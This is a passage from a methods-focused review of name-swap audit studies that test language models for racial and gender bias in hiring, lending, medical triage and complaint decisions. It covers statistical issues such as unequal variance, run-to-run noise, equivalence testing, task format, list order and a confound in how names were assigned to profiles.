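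This is related to the Heckman-Siegelman problem but is not an instance of it. A gap can change direction with the bar only if one group's scores spread more widely than another's. Nghiem and colleagues found that some groups, often those with Hispanic or Asian names, appeared more often in the extreme cases of wording, but no group was disproportionately at the top or bottom of the judges' scores. If the spreads are equal, the changed decisions cancel out between groups and the gap is zero at every bar, even though the name has changed individual outcomes.

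How much the names themselves changed the output is less certain. The figures in the table include the disagreement that would arise from rerunning the model with the same name, and 72 to 88 percent of the extreme cases under name swaps were also extreme under reruns. The researchers attribute the remainder to the demographic contrast, partly because names from the same racial group produced fewer extreme differences than names from different groups. But they gave both Black versions the surname Washington and both White versions Schwartz. Same-group pairs therefore differed only in the first name, and a smaller change in the text may by itself produce a smaller change in the output.

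So there is good reason to look beyond averages, but no demonstration yet that a model's racial gap reverses as the bar moves.

### What a model test can record

No published test of a language model appears to have applied Neumark's correction. *Computer says 'no'* (2023), an audit of ChatGPT that follows the correspondence method closely, corrects its standard errors to account for several candidates sharing a vacancy and adjusts for testing many groups at once. Those corrections help avoid mistaking chance differences for real ones, but they don't address unequal variance.

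The omission matters less than it would in a study of employers, because a model can supply what employers never reveal. Neumark has to infer the spread from the slope because all he has is a yes or a no. A researcher with scores can estimate them separately. With $S_i$ for the score of dossier $i$ and $Q_i$ for its stated quality, one can fit

$$S_i = \alpha + \beta R_i + \delta Q_i + \kappa R_i Q_i + \varepsilon_i$$

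The coefficient $\beta$ is the shift in score for a Black-sounding name on a dossier with $Q_i = 0$. If $\kappa$ differs from zero, the name changes how much quality raises the score. The spread of $\varepsilon_i$, computed separately for each group of names, shows whether scores are more erratic for one group. Researchers can therefore measure whether $b$ is the same for both groups, an assumption they cannot fully check with employers' callbacks.

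The design requires dossiers of different quality, which are easy to make. For each job, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) starts from one résumé and creates seven weaker versions by deleting one or more of three required qualifications, and seven stronger ones by adding one or more of three preferred qualifications. The analysis covers 840 combinations of résumé version and evaluator, and models both the score and the probability of making the shortlist. A name-swap test could run all fifteen versions under each name.

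Scores also have limits. A five-point rating only records which of four thresholds a dossier clears, so if a model gives most good dossiers a 5, the ratings can't show whether it prefers one to another. Asking for a score out of 100 may help, if the model uses the whole range. For yes-or-no questions, the probability that the model assigns to each answer gives a finer measure. A model that always prints its likelier answer prints "yes" whether the probability of "yes" is 60 or 90 percent, so the printed answers don't change when a name moves it from one to the other. That is a change of about 1.8 on the log-odds scale that Tamkin and colleagues used. Some companies don't release these probabilities, and a model that reasons at length may have nearly settled on an answer before the probabilities are measured. In those cases the researcher can run the prompt many times and count each answer.

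Once the researcher has the scores, plotting the gap at every cutoff takes no further prompts. Employers can then find the gap at the cutoff they use, whether they interview only the top 5 percent or reject only the bottom fifth. The researcher should still name the main cutoff in advance, because among many cutoffs there will usually be one where the gap looks alarming by chance.

### Whether a variance-driven gap is spurious

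Both critics and followers of Heckman and Siegelman call a gap without a penalty "spurious", which can mislead. The researcher assigned the names at random, so the names did cause those applicants to lose callbacks. But it would be wrong to infer that employers value Black applicants less. Neumark grants that one could call the employers' behavior "second-moment" statistical discrimination, after the statistical term for a measure of spread. The employers judge an applicant by a belief about how much members of the group vary, rather than how good they are on average.

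He sets aside the effect of unequal variance for two reasons. Whether assumptions about variance are discriminatory is a legal question, and to his knowledge legal writing does not treat them that way. His stronger reason is that the effect depends on the level of qualifications the researcher chose, while the penalty $\gamma$ applies at every level. Researchers give all their applicants nearly the same qualifications, but real applicants range widely, and some are above the bar, where the advantage reverses.

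A realistic applicant pool shrinks the effect but doesn't necessarily remove it. If the spreads are again 1.25 and 1, and stated quality varies with a standard deviation of 2, a bar that gives callbacks to 21.2 percent of White applicants gives them to 19.9 percent of Black applicants. The gap falls from 5.3 percentage points to 1.3. It would disappear only if the average applicant were exactly at the bar, which would mean half of applicants got callbacks, and such jobs are rare. Black applicants as a group would still be slightly less likely to get callbacks in this market, even though no employer disliked them or thought them worse.

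Neumark and Rich found that risk aversion doesn't explain the discrimination in their results. If employers were avoiding the groups they were less sure about, the groups that suffer discrimination would have the larger spread. This was true in only about half of their estimates, and in Belgium the Turkish applicants had the smaller spread.

For a language model, the case for disregarding such a gap is weaker still. Neumark wants to isolate $\gamma$ because he is asking about employers' attitudes and average beliefs. Someone auditing a résumé screener usually wants to know whether the name changes who gets an interview, and it does if it makes the model less responsive to good qualifications. This hurts the strongest applicants named Lakisha and helps the weakest. An average gap of zero describes neither group, and a gap at one cutoff describes only the applicants near it. If the employer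 has a fixed cutoff and a known applicant pool, the gap at that cutoff in that pool is the relevant number, whatever mixture of shift and spread produced it. The mixture matters when the employer changes the cutoff or when someone wants to apply the result to another employer.

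## Telling a name effect from a model's own noise

An employer who calls Emily but not Lakisha, though their applications match, may be discriminating, or may have read Lakisha's after filling the last interview slot. Language models raise a similar problem because their answers can change between two runs of the same prompt. Both kinds of experiment have to separate the effect of the name from variation that would have occurred anyway.

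### What a few applications reveal about one employer

Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, treat each application as the toss of a weighted coin. An employer calls back applicants with White-sounding names with probability $p_W$ and those with Black-sounding names with probability $p_B$, and discriminates if the two differ. Researchers see only the callbacks, and most employers in Boston and Chicago received just four applications, two of each kind. Suppose one of them called both applicants with White-sounding names and neither of the others. An employer who ignored names and picked two applicants at random would produce this pattern one time in six, since there are six ways to pick two people from four. That is much too often for the pattern alone to show that an employer discriminates.

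The rest of the study provides further evidence. Among jobs that called back exactly two applicants, Kline and Walters estimate that at most 56 percent did not discriminate, and 34 percent called only the two with White-sounding names. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{no discrimination} \mid \text{only White-sounding names called}) \le \frac{\tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.56}{0.34} \approx 0.27$$

So at least 73 percent of the employers with this record discriminate, but nobody can tell which ones. Sending more applications helps only slowly. In a model that Kline and Walters fitted to a later experiment, 17 percent of employers discriminate by race. With ten applications per job, an investigator would identify 7 to 10 percent of the discriminators and wrongly accuse fewer than 0.2 percent of the others.

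Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, avoided this problem by applying to the same companies repeatedly. They chose 108 large companies and up to 125 entry-level jobs at each, every job in a different county. Most jobs received eight applications in four pairs, with one White-sounding and one Black-sounding name per pair. Sending a single application to each job would also give an unbiased average gap, but the estimate would depend partly on which jobs happened to get which name. With pairs, a job that never calls anyone contributes a difference of zero.

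The companies contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with White-sounding names and 23.0 percent of those with Black-sounding names, out of almost 84,000 applications. (*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gives the gap as 1.6 points, but the article Kline and colleagues published reports 2.1, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap of 2.12 points matches the human gap rather than exceeding it.) With up to a thousand applications per company, Kline and colleagues could also compare companies. The standard deviation of the racial gap across companies was 1.9 points. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a standard that allows for about one company on such a list to be wrongly included. For individual jobs, they could conclude only that discrimination occurred in at least 7 percent.

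Their results for gender show that a small average gap can hide larger gaps at individual companies. Men and women were about equally likely to hear back overall, but the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies because some favored men and others favored women.

### Putting one dossier to a model many times

A researcher can send a model the same dossier hundreds of times under each name, in separate sessions. The researcher can then use the share of yes answers under each name to estimate $p_W$ and $p_B$ for that one dossier, which no correspondence study can do. It takes about 390 runs under each name to tell a 60 percent chance of a yes from a 50 percent chance, but only about a dozen to tell 90 percent from 30.

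Running one dossier many times under each of two names can support a claim such as "the model is less likely to advance this applicant as Lakisha Washington than as Emily Walsh". A claim about race needs more names, and a claim about applicants in general needs more dossiers. Most researchers therefore use many dossiers and run each one once per name. This tests whether a model favors one group on average, but it can't show which applicants the model treats differently.

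### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, by Gao, Jiang and Yan, copies the design of the experiment on 108 companies, including its four pairs per job. The model plays a hiring manager. It receives the company, job title, location and date of a real advertisement, and answers yes or no to a single profile. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the White-sounding name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and the Black-sounding name in 443.

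To judge whether chance could produce this, Gao and his coauthors use McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs that got the same answer twice. If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be equally likely to go either way. We would expect about 698 in each direction, with a standard deviation of 19, and 953 is almost 14 standard deviations above that. With $b$ and $c$ for the two counts, the test statistic is

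$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{509^2}{1396} \approx 186$$

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs come from each advertisement. If something about a job affects how the model responds to names, all four pairs may differ in the same direction, and the study then contains less information than the number of pairs suggests. The researchers resampled whole advertisements with replacement 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. The resulting 95 percent interval runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points, almost the same as the interval calculated by treating all the pairs as independent.

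Shared names may matter more than shared advertisements. The name lists contain roughly forty first names per race, so each name recurs in hundreds of pairs, and the intervals don't account for this. Suppose callback rates for names of the same race have a standard deviation of one point. By the earlier formula for differences among names, this variation alone would give the gap a standard error of about 0.23 points. If we add the squares of this and the existing standard error of 0.16 points, since the errors are independent, the combined standard error is about 0.28 points. The interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap would still be well away from zero, but the interval for a gap of half a point would include it.

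The table shows seven of the fourteen models. Positive gaps favor White-sounding names.

| Model | Yes only to White-sounding name | Yes only to Black-sounding name | Split pairs, share of all | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 381 | 527 | 3.8% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) |
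| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (2025) | 786 | 881 | 6.9% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 511 | 895 | 5.9% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) |

Of the thirteen models released from 2024 on, nine significantly favored Black-sounding names and four showed no clear gap. The researchers read this as a reversal between generations of models. They may be right, but their only model from before 2024 is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which also answered yes for 91 percent of applicants, the highest rate of any model. As with unequal variance between groups, a model's threshold for answering yes can affect the size of its gap.

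OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b split twice as many pairs as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the splits went almost equally in both directions. Its answers may be erratic whatever the name, or it may react strongly to names in ways that cancel out. Rerunning the prompts with the name unchanged would help show which, but Gao and his coauthors did not do this. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero and assumed the answers were repeatable.

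### The noise floor

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. They ran a medical agent ten times on each of sixteen invented cases, from triage to prescription, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. On average, two runs of the same case disagreed on a decision 8.7 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 2.2 percent for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9 percent for advising caution with a controlled drug, for which the prompt gave no criteria.

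Across six models, the noise floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. Size didn't predict it, since the two smallest models of known size had the lowest and the highest floors. In the first agent, all ten runs agreed on 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so all the disagreement came from the other 21.

Suppose a model says yes to a dossier with probability $p_W$ under the White-sounding name and $p_B$ under the Black-sounding one. Two runs under the same name disagree with probability $f = 2p(1-p)$, which is the noise floor for that name. One run under each name gives different answers with probability

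$$d = p_W(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_W) = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_W + f_B) + (p_W - p_B)^2$$

The share of answers that flip is therefore the average noise floor plus the square of the name's effect. If changing the name lowers the chance of a yes from 50 to 40 percent, the flip rate is 50 percent, only one point above the average noise floor of 49 percent. Noise makes the net gap less precise, but its expected value is still $p_W - p_B$, here the full ten points, because random changes are as likely to favor one name as the other.

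A high flip rate therefore doesn't prove bias, and a name can have a large effect even when the flip rate is at or below the noise floor. If a dossier passes 60 percent of the time under the White-sounding name and 80 percent under the other, answers under the two names differ in 44 percent of pairs, while two runs under the White-sounding name differ in 48 percent. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend measuring the floor under both conditions and testing the direction of any difference with a paired test such as McNemar's. McNemar's test works with one run per name even if the model is noisy, so the gaps in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* don't depend on repeatable answers.

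But the net gap misses effects that cancel out across dossiers, just as the average gender gap hid the differences between companies. Detecting these effects requires running each dossier repeatedly under each name.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee repeatable answers. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, it eliminated inconsistent answers in three of the four models they ran on their own computer and reduced them from 23.8 to 2.7 percent in the fourth. But gpt-oss-20b, which they used through a commercial service, still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3 percent of comparisons. Such services process many users' requests together, and the grouping can affect rounding in the model's calculations. If the larger gpt-oss-120b is similar, noise explains only a small part of its 11.7 percent of split pairs, and the rest are effects of the names that largely cancel out. This is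 a guess, since the models and tasks differ.

Temperature zero also changes what the test measures. If an employer's system picks its words with some randomness, a name that lowers the chance of a yes from 51 to 49 percent has little effect, but at temperature zero the same name changes the answer from yes to no every time.

A noise floor measured on one installation may not hold on another, because the hardware and the precision of its arithmetic can also affect a model's decisions. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) changed only the precision, keeping the model, the records and the cutoff fixed. One common setting altered about 40 of 204,204 decisions on each of two graphics processors. Of the people affected on at least one processor, only 38 percent were affected on both. A more aggressive setting led a larger model to select 54 percent of people instead of 45 percent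 in a task about employment, and to pass a test of equal treatment by sex that it had failed before. When Zhang and Chu made it select the original number of people, it again failed one of the test's two criteria.

### Names and noise in pain treatment

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews compared name effects directly with the noise floor. They gave four models six emergency cases, such as a broken thigh bone, and asked how severe the patient's pain was and which painkiller to give. Each case appeared with names from eight groups, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. The table shows how often the models changed their decision on whether to recommend a strong opioid. A seed is a number that fixes a model's random choices.

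| Model | Same name, new seed (noise floor) | White man's name against another group's, new seed | White man's name against another group's, same seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.3% | 11.8% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 16.0% | 18.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.0% | 9.2% | 2.9% |

The first two columns of percentages are the fair comparison because both include the noise of a new seed, and their values are close. Reusing the seed removes some of that noise, so comparing the last column with the floor would make the models look less sensitive to names than they are. In a second study of 24 model configurations, changing the identity altered answers more often than a rerun did, but by a median of only half a percentage point.

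Rerunning a prompt doesn't reveal noise that comes from the choice of names. Gemma rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of White men, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two names used for White men. The other groups' ratings were 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's on a ten-point scale, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported that Gemma rates White men's pain lower than other groups'. They did not formally test the difference between the two names, so attributing the gap to one name is still tentative.

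### Profiling and arbitrariness

Noise matters even when it cancels in the net gap, because each applicant gets only one answer, and a random rejection harms her as much as a biased one. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) therefore measured noise and bias separately, using writing style as the cue. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, each rewrote 1,000 real complaints about banks in 36 styles that differed in the writer's apparent age, education, social class and region. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should get money.

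Priest calls it profiling when a system consistently treats one kind of writer better. Older, better-educated and wealthier-sounding writers got slightly more generous outcomes, but rates of monetary awards never differed by more than half a point between groups. Arbitrariness means a decision changes with details that shouldn't matter, such as a paraphrase, the order of the answer options or a rerun. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time, depending on the system.

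Two independent rewrites in every style helped to separate the effect of style from that of the particular wording. If a system responds to the style, its scores should shift the same way in both rewrites. For the one system that gave probabilities, these shared shifts accounted for only 1.6 percent of the variation among versions of a complaint. Another 47 percent depended on which model had done the rewriting, 39 percent was mostly due to the particular paraphrase, and nearly all the rest came from option order and reruns. Some rewrites also changed facts. Two other models flagged important changes in 3.3 and 11.7 percent of the rewrites in a sample, but leaving out the flagged versions barely reduced the disagreement.

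The two problems also need different remedies. When Priest had every complaint rewritten in one plain style before the decision, the education and class gaps of one system, GPT-4o-mini, shrank by about 90 percent, but its decisions were hardly more consistent. Name-swap tests don't use paraphrases, but their results can also include both the net gap between groups and how often an applicant's outcome changes for no good reason.

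### When finding no gap means something

A study can fail to find a gap because there is none or because it is too small to detect one. For paired yes-or-no answers, the smallest gap that a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting at the 5 percent level is roughly

$$g_{min} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $\pi$ is the share of pairs that split. At GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of 5.8 percent, 24,024 pairs can detect a gap of 0.4 points, but 801 pairs can detect only one of 2.4 points, which is larger than the average gap at the 108 companies. If noise raises the share of split pairs to 15 percent, the figure for 801 pairs becomes 3.8 points. Noise doesn't bias the gap, but it can hide it. Averaging several runs per name reduces the problem.

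The number of pairs can also overstate the evidence. Young and Matthews's first study has 60 pairs per group, but they come from only six cases. If each case is counted once, the strongest possible result is that all six differ in the same direction, which happens by chance in 2 of 64 arrangements, a p-value of 0.031. The study compares seven groups with White men, and correcting for seven tests requires a p-value below about 0.007, so with this way of counting it could not have found a significant difference however biased the models were. The second study added 50 cases written by a clinician.

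Researchers can test the formula in practice by introducing a disparity of known size and seeing whether their analysis detects it, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

An equivalence test can show that two groups fare equally to within a chosen margin, which a nonsignificant result can't do even with enough data. The researcher sets the margin at the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the 90 percent interval for the gap lies entirely inside it. All 574 differences in pain ratings across the 24 configurations were within one point on the ten-point scale. On the clinician's cases, all but one of 238 were within a quarter of a point. That is good evidence that the models rated different groups' pain almost equally on these cases.

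The null results on opioids justify less confidence than the one on hiring. In the first opioid study, the intervals included differences of about 20 percentage points in either direction. In the second, only 170 of 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid were demonstrably within five points. In the hiring study, the interval for GPT-5.4-mini rules out a gap of more than about 0.2 points in favor of White-sounding names, a tenth of the gap among human employers.

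Researchers should set the margin before they see the results. Priest acknowledges setting the margin for monetary awards, one percentage point, only after seeing the main results. Even a gap of half a point may matter when only about 9 percent of complaints lead to a payment.

Testing many groups and models produces false alarms, since one test in twenty will be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5 percent by the number of tests. With fourteen models, the threshold becomes 0.36 percent, and two of the nine gaps in favor of Black-sounding names, those of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer significant.

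Corrections also make real effects harder to find, however. None of the 1,386 comparisons in Young and Matthews's second study remained significant after a correction across the whole study, but six did when the correction was applied within each model and outcome. All six favored Black patients and came from prompts that stated the patient's race. In one, a version of DeepSeek offered Black men an opioid 10 percentage points more often than White men. The study-wide result alone would hide this pattern, which is consistent with other evidence that models respond differently to stated race than to names.

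A null result also means little if the model isn't judging the person described. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case. Two of the four models copied that rating every time, and the other two did so in most answers. The pilot found no bias because there was no judgment for a name to affect. Young and Matthews removed the ratings before the main study.

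Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, found a similar problem in hiring, which he calls the "Illusion of Neutrality". He gave thirteen versions of consumer chatbots three résumés, each for a matching job. On two of the three, xAI's Grok 3 gave every racial and gender group the same average score as a résumé with no name. He then submitted the résumés for the wrong jobs. For a job in human resources, Grok scored the human resources résumé 92, one from a bank's call center 92 and a finance manager's 89. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave them 83, 61 and 24. Grok's scores did reflect quality to some extent, since they differed among the three résumés when each went to its own job. But they barely depended on whether the experience fit the job, so its equal scores across names are weak evidence of fairness.

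Researchers can check whether a model responds to the facts in any name-swap test by also changing a fact that ought to matter. Priest edited 200 complaints to create two versions, one with a documented bank error and one in which the customer was at fault. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often when the bank had made the error. The model clearly responded to the facts, while the largest gap between writing styles was half a percentage point.

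## Rating one applicant, ranking several, and tests that models recognize

Published name-swap tests have produced conflicting results about which groups language models favor, even when they test the same model. The clearest example is GPT-3.5, which ran the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, because so many researchers used it. Gaebler and colleagues found that it rated women and minority applicants slightly higher for teaching jobs. But *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, by Gao and coauthors, found that the 2023 version of the model favored White-sounding names for entry-level jobs and approved men 1.92 percentage points more often than women.

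Other early studies add to the confusion. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, had GPT-3.5 score ten résumés under 32 names. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to email a named applicant the outcome of an application, without saying what the outcome was. Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, had two models choose among named candidates and suggest salaries.

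| Study | Models | Task | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and four others | Give a number about one person, such as a price to offer | White people and men; Black women did worst |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B, three sizes of Llama 2 | Write one applicant an acceptance or a rejection | Varied by model; Hispanic men did worst in three of the five |
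| Armstrong and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Score one résumé from 1 to 100 | White names by about a point on one prompt; no clear racial gap on another |
| *Computer says 'no'* | GPT-3.5 | Score, in Dutch, the chance of inviting one applicant | Dutch names by 1.0 to 2.4 points out of 100; no gender gap |
| Nghiem and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B | Choose one name from a list | White women |
| Nghiem and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B | Suggest a salary for one applicant | Men over women; Black men often over White men |

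Developers have since replaced all these models, so the table is useful mainly as evidence about the tests. GPT-3.5 rated one applicant at a time in Gaebler, Armstrong and the Dutch-language test, yet their results still disagree, so the difference between rating applicants separately and comparing them can't fully explain the disagreement.

The studies also used different résumés, names and instructions, any of which may matter. When Armstrong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate a résumé, White names scored 0.75 to 1.14 points higher than other groups' names. When they asked how likely it was to hire the candidate, they found no significant effect of race. In *Computer says 'no'*, two Central African men's names, Gaetan Bihsinga and Tanguy Mangala, averaged 62.6 and 69.7 points, a larger difference than any between ethnic groups. Each of the 812 names had few runs, so some of that difference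 may be chance. Still, two researchers using short lists of names could easily find gaps in opposite directions.

A model can also favor one disadvantaged group and penalize another. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarizes a 2025 experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés, in which five models favored women but penalized Black men.

### How the task can change the result

Nghiem and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favored different groups when choosing among candidates than when suggesting a salary for one. When it chose from eight names, it picked White women most often in 28 of 40 occupations. When it read one candidate's biography and suggested a salary, it suggested less for White women than for White men in 19 of 28 occupations and more in none. It picked Black men most often in only one occupation, but suggested higher salaries for them than for White men in 16 of those 28 occupations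 and lower salaries in one.

Part of the explanation is that a choice can magnify a slight preference. Suppose a model scores applicants out of 5 and adds 0.1 for one group. If it must choose between two otherwise identical applicants, it will pick the favored one every time. If it ranks four applicants whose merits are a full point apart, the bonus will never change the order. If it rates applicants separately in whole numbers, the bonus will raise the rating of about one in ten favored applicants. The same preference could therefore lead a researcher to report a huge gap, no gap or a small one. When Nghiem and colleagues asked a model to choose, they gave it only the candidates' names and told it that their education and experience were similar, so it had little else to base its choice on.

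A constant bonus can't explain why the same model would choose women more often but recommend lower pay for them. The hiring and pay questions may call up different associations, since people write about hiring more women and also about women earning less. Nghiem and colleagues suspect that post-training plays a role. But they changed the question and the number of candidates at the same time, so their results can't show which change mattered.

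Keita and colleagues provide evidence that measured bias depends on what the model is asked, even when it always sees one applicant at a time. The models they tested estimated higher salaries for the male versions of résumés, but their job recommendations for the same people leaned only slightly toward management for men.

### FairFund-Bench

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tests the effect of format directly by putting the same kind of request to 14 models in several ways. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modeled on real crowdfunding campaigns. Each appeal had versions for four racial groups and two genders, which made 600 requests. Lukk signaled race and gender only through names, choosing ones that people rate as about equally competent and hardworking.

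The models rated a single request from 1 to 5, ranked several requests by priority, or divided $10,000 among several people. For the ranking and division tasks, Lukk used both transparent and disguised prompts. In a transparent prompt about race, four people with different names tell the same story. In a disguised prompt, their stories also differ, which makes the contrast between names harder to spot.

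A disguised prompt raises an obvious problem, because the person with the White name may simply have the more moving story. Lukk handled this by rotating names, stories and positions across prompts:

| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
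| 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

Each group appears once with every story and once in every position, so the groups can be compared fairly by their averages over all four prompts, but not within a single prompt.

In the single ratings, the models scored claimants with Black names 0.09 points higher than White claimants, those with Hispanic names 0.06 higher and those with Asian names 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions behind White ones on average, or about one place in every fifteen prompts. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions behind, although the interval just includes zero. Black claimants, who had the largest advantage in ratings, ranked level with White ones. The reversal is clear only for Asian names, and it is small. The design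 also can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of seeing several people together, because the models never rated several people in one prompt.

The contrast was more striking in the money task. When the appeals differed only in names suggesting race or gender, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. Grok 4.20 was the main exception, splitting the money equally in only about a third of the race prompts. In disguised prompts, the median model split the money equally 2 percent of the time for race and 28 percent for gender. Compared with an equal share of $2,500, the average racial gap was $36 in transparent prompts and $121 in disguised ones. The average gender gap was $25 in transparent prompts and $102 in disguised ones.

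These dollar figures are averages of absolute gaps, so they don't show which group got more, and chance alone would make them larger than zero. Each model made 120 disguised allocations to each racial group. If the amounts had a standard deviation of $500 for reasons unrelated to race, two groups treated alike would still differ by about $50 on average. Equal splitting removes nearly all of this variation from the transparent prompts. Some of the increase from $36 to $121 may therefore be noise rather than bias that the transparent prompts concealed.

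The content of the appeals mattered much more than the names. On average, the models gave $469 more to people whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people whose own choices had caused it.

Lukk argues that format can explain why earlier studies disagree. His ratings agree with those of Gaebler and colleagues, and he compares his rankings with the results of Salinas, An, Armstrong and the Dutch-language test. But those last four studies all asked about one person at a time, so ranking can't be the reason they found gaps in favor of White people. His results are better evidence that format can change a measured gap than that it explains why these studies disagree.

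### Hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took twelve existing profiles for each area and put every profile under the 40 names Lukk had used. Five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated each profile from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, and ranked profiles in groups of four. They sent the models 40,726 requests, including those for follow-up experiments.

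The study included 36 planned comparisons, covering four group differences in three fields and three formats. None remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The study also did not find the predicted change in direction between rating and ranking.

Black applicants may still have a small advantage in the ratings, of 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, about half what Lukk found. Both 95 percent intervals exclude zero before the correction. In triage, the difference was only 0.003 points. The models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than White ones. The interval runs from 0.5 points less often to 0.2 points more often.

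The size of the gap that the null result rules out depends on the format. In all three fields, the data rule out a rating advantage for Black applicants as large as Lukk's 0.09 points. In ranking, the original hiring sample was too small to detect small gaps reliably. It had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.25 positions, nearly four times the penalty Lukk found for Asian claimants. After seeing that result, Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 sets of four profiles to the original 150. In the larger sample, Black and White applicants differed by 0.008 positions, and an equivalence test put the true difference below 0.052.

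They compare this limit with Lukk's penalty of 0.067 positions and conclude that a penalty of that size does not occur in hiring. But Lukk's figure was for Asian claimants, while the larger sample gives a precise estimate for Black applicants, whom Lukk's models had not penalized in rankings. The larger sample therefore leaves open whether Asian applicants face a small ranking penalty in hiring. In lending and triage, the smallest gaps the study could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so it can't rule out a penalty as small as Lukk's for any group.

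The two studies also treated ties differently. Lukk asked for a strict order and counted any answer with a tie as invalid. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, because a model that must order identical applications has to choose arbitrarily. Their models tied every set of identical applications, so the transparent rankings produced no estimate of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that part of Lukk's reversal may have come from forcing the models to choose.

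That explanation can account for only part of it. Vohra and Ravikiran reanalyzed Lukk's data and found an Asian penalty of 0.050 positions in transparent prompts and 0.075 in disguised ones. The penalty was larger in the disguised prompts even though allowing ties would have made almost no difference there, since Lukk's models had tried to give a tie in only 0.06 percent of the disguised prompts about race.

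Differences in quality between the profiles may matter more. Each disguised ranking in the later study contained four profiles from different levels of quality. A slight preference for a name can't change the order of applicants who are far apart in quality, as in the example with the bonus of 0.1. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their analysis by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but their estimates for planted disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 were indistinguishable from zero. This check also can't reveal a preference that is too weak to change the ranking.

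They also reran Lukk's own appeals on their five models. Black claimants again did better in ratings, by about 0.19 points, and Asian claimants did worse in rankings, by about 0.06 positions. Both intervals include zero. The pattern may be specific to requests for charity, but this rerun is too imprecise to establish that.

### List order and a hidden confound

In the disguised rankings, applicants gained 0.11 positions from being listed first. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, about twice the largest effect of race or gender in the same rankings (0.049), although the difference between the two was not statistically significant. A researcher who always listed the White applicant first could therefore report a gap in favor of White applicants that came entirely from the order. Both studies prevented this by rotating the positions.

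Vohra and Ravikiran also found a confound in one of their own checks. They reworded the rating instructions to see whether the results would hold, and White names averaged 3.43 while Black names averaged 3.01. With the original wording in the main experiment, the averages had been 3.15 and 3.20. A harmless change of wording seemed to have produced a large bias.

The cause was the schedule that paired names with applications. It cycled through both lists in a way that matched each application with only certain names, and Black names ended up on weaker applications. Even under the original wording, the applications that carried Black names in this check averaged 2.96, against 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers reassigned the names to give every application an equal share of each group, the averages were 3.17 for White names and 3.23 for Black names.

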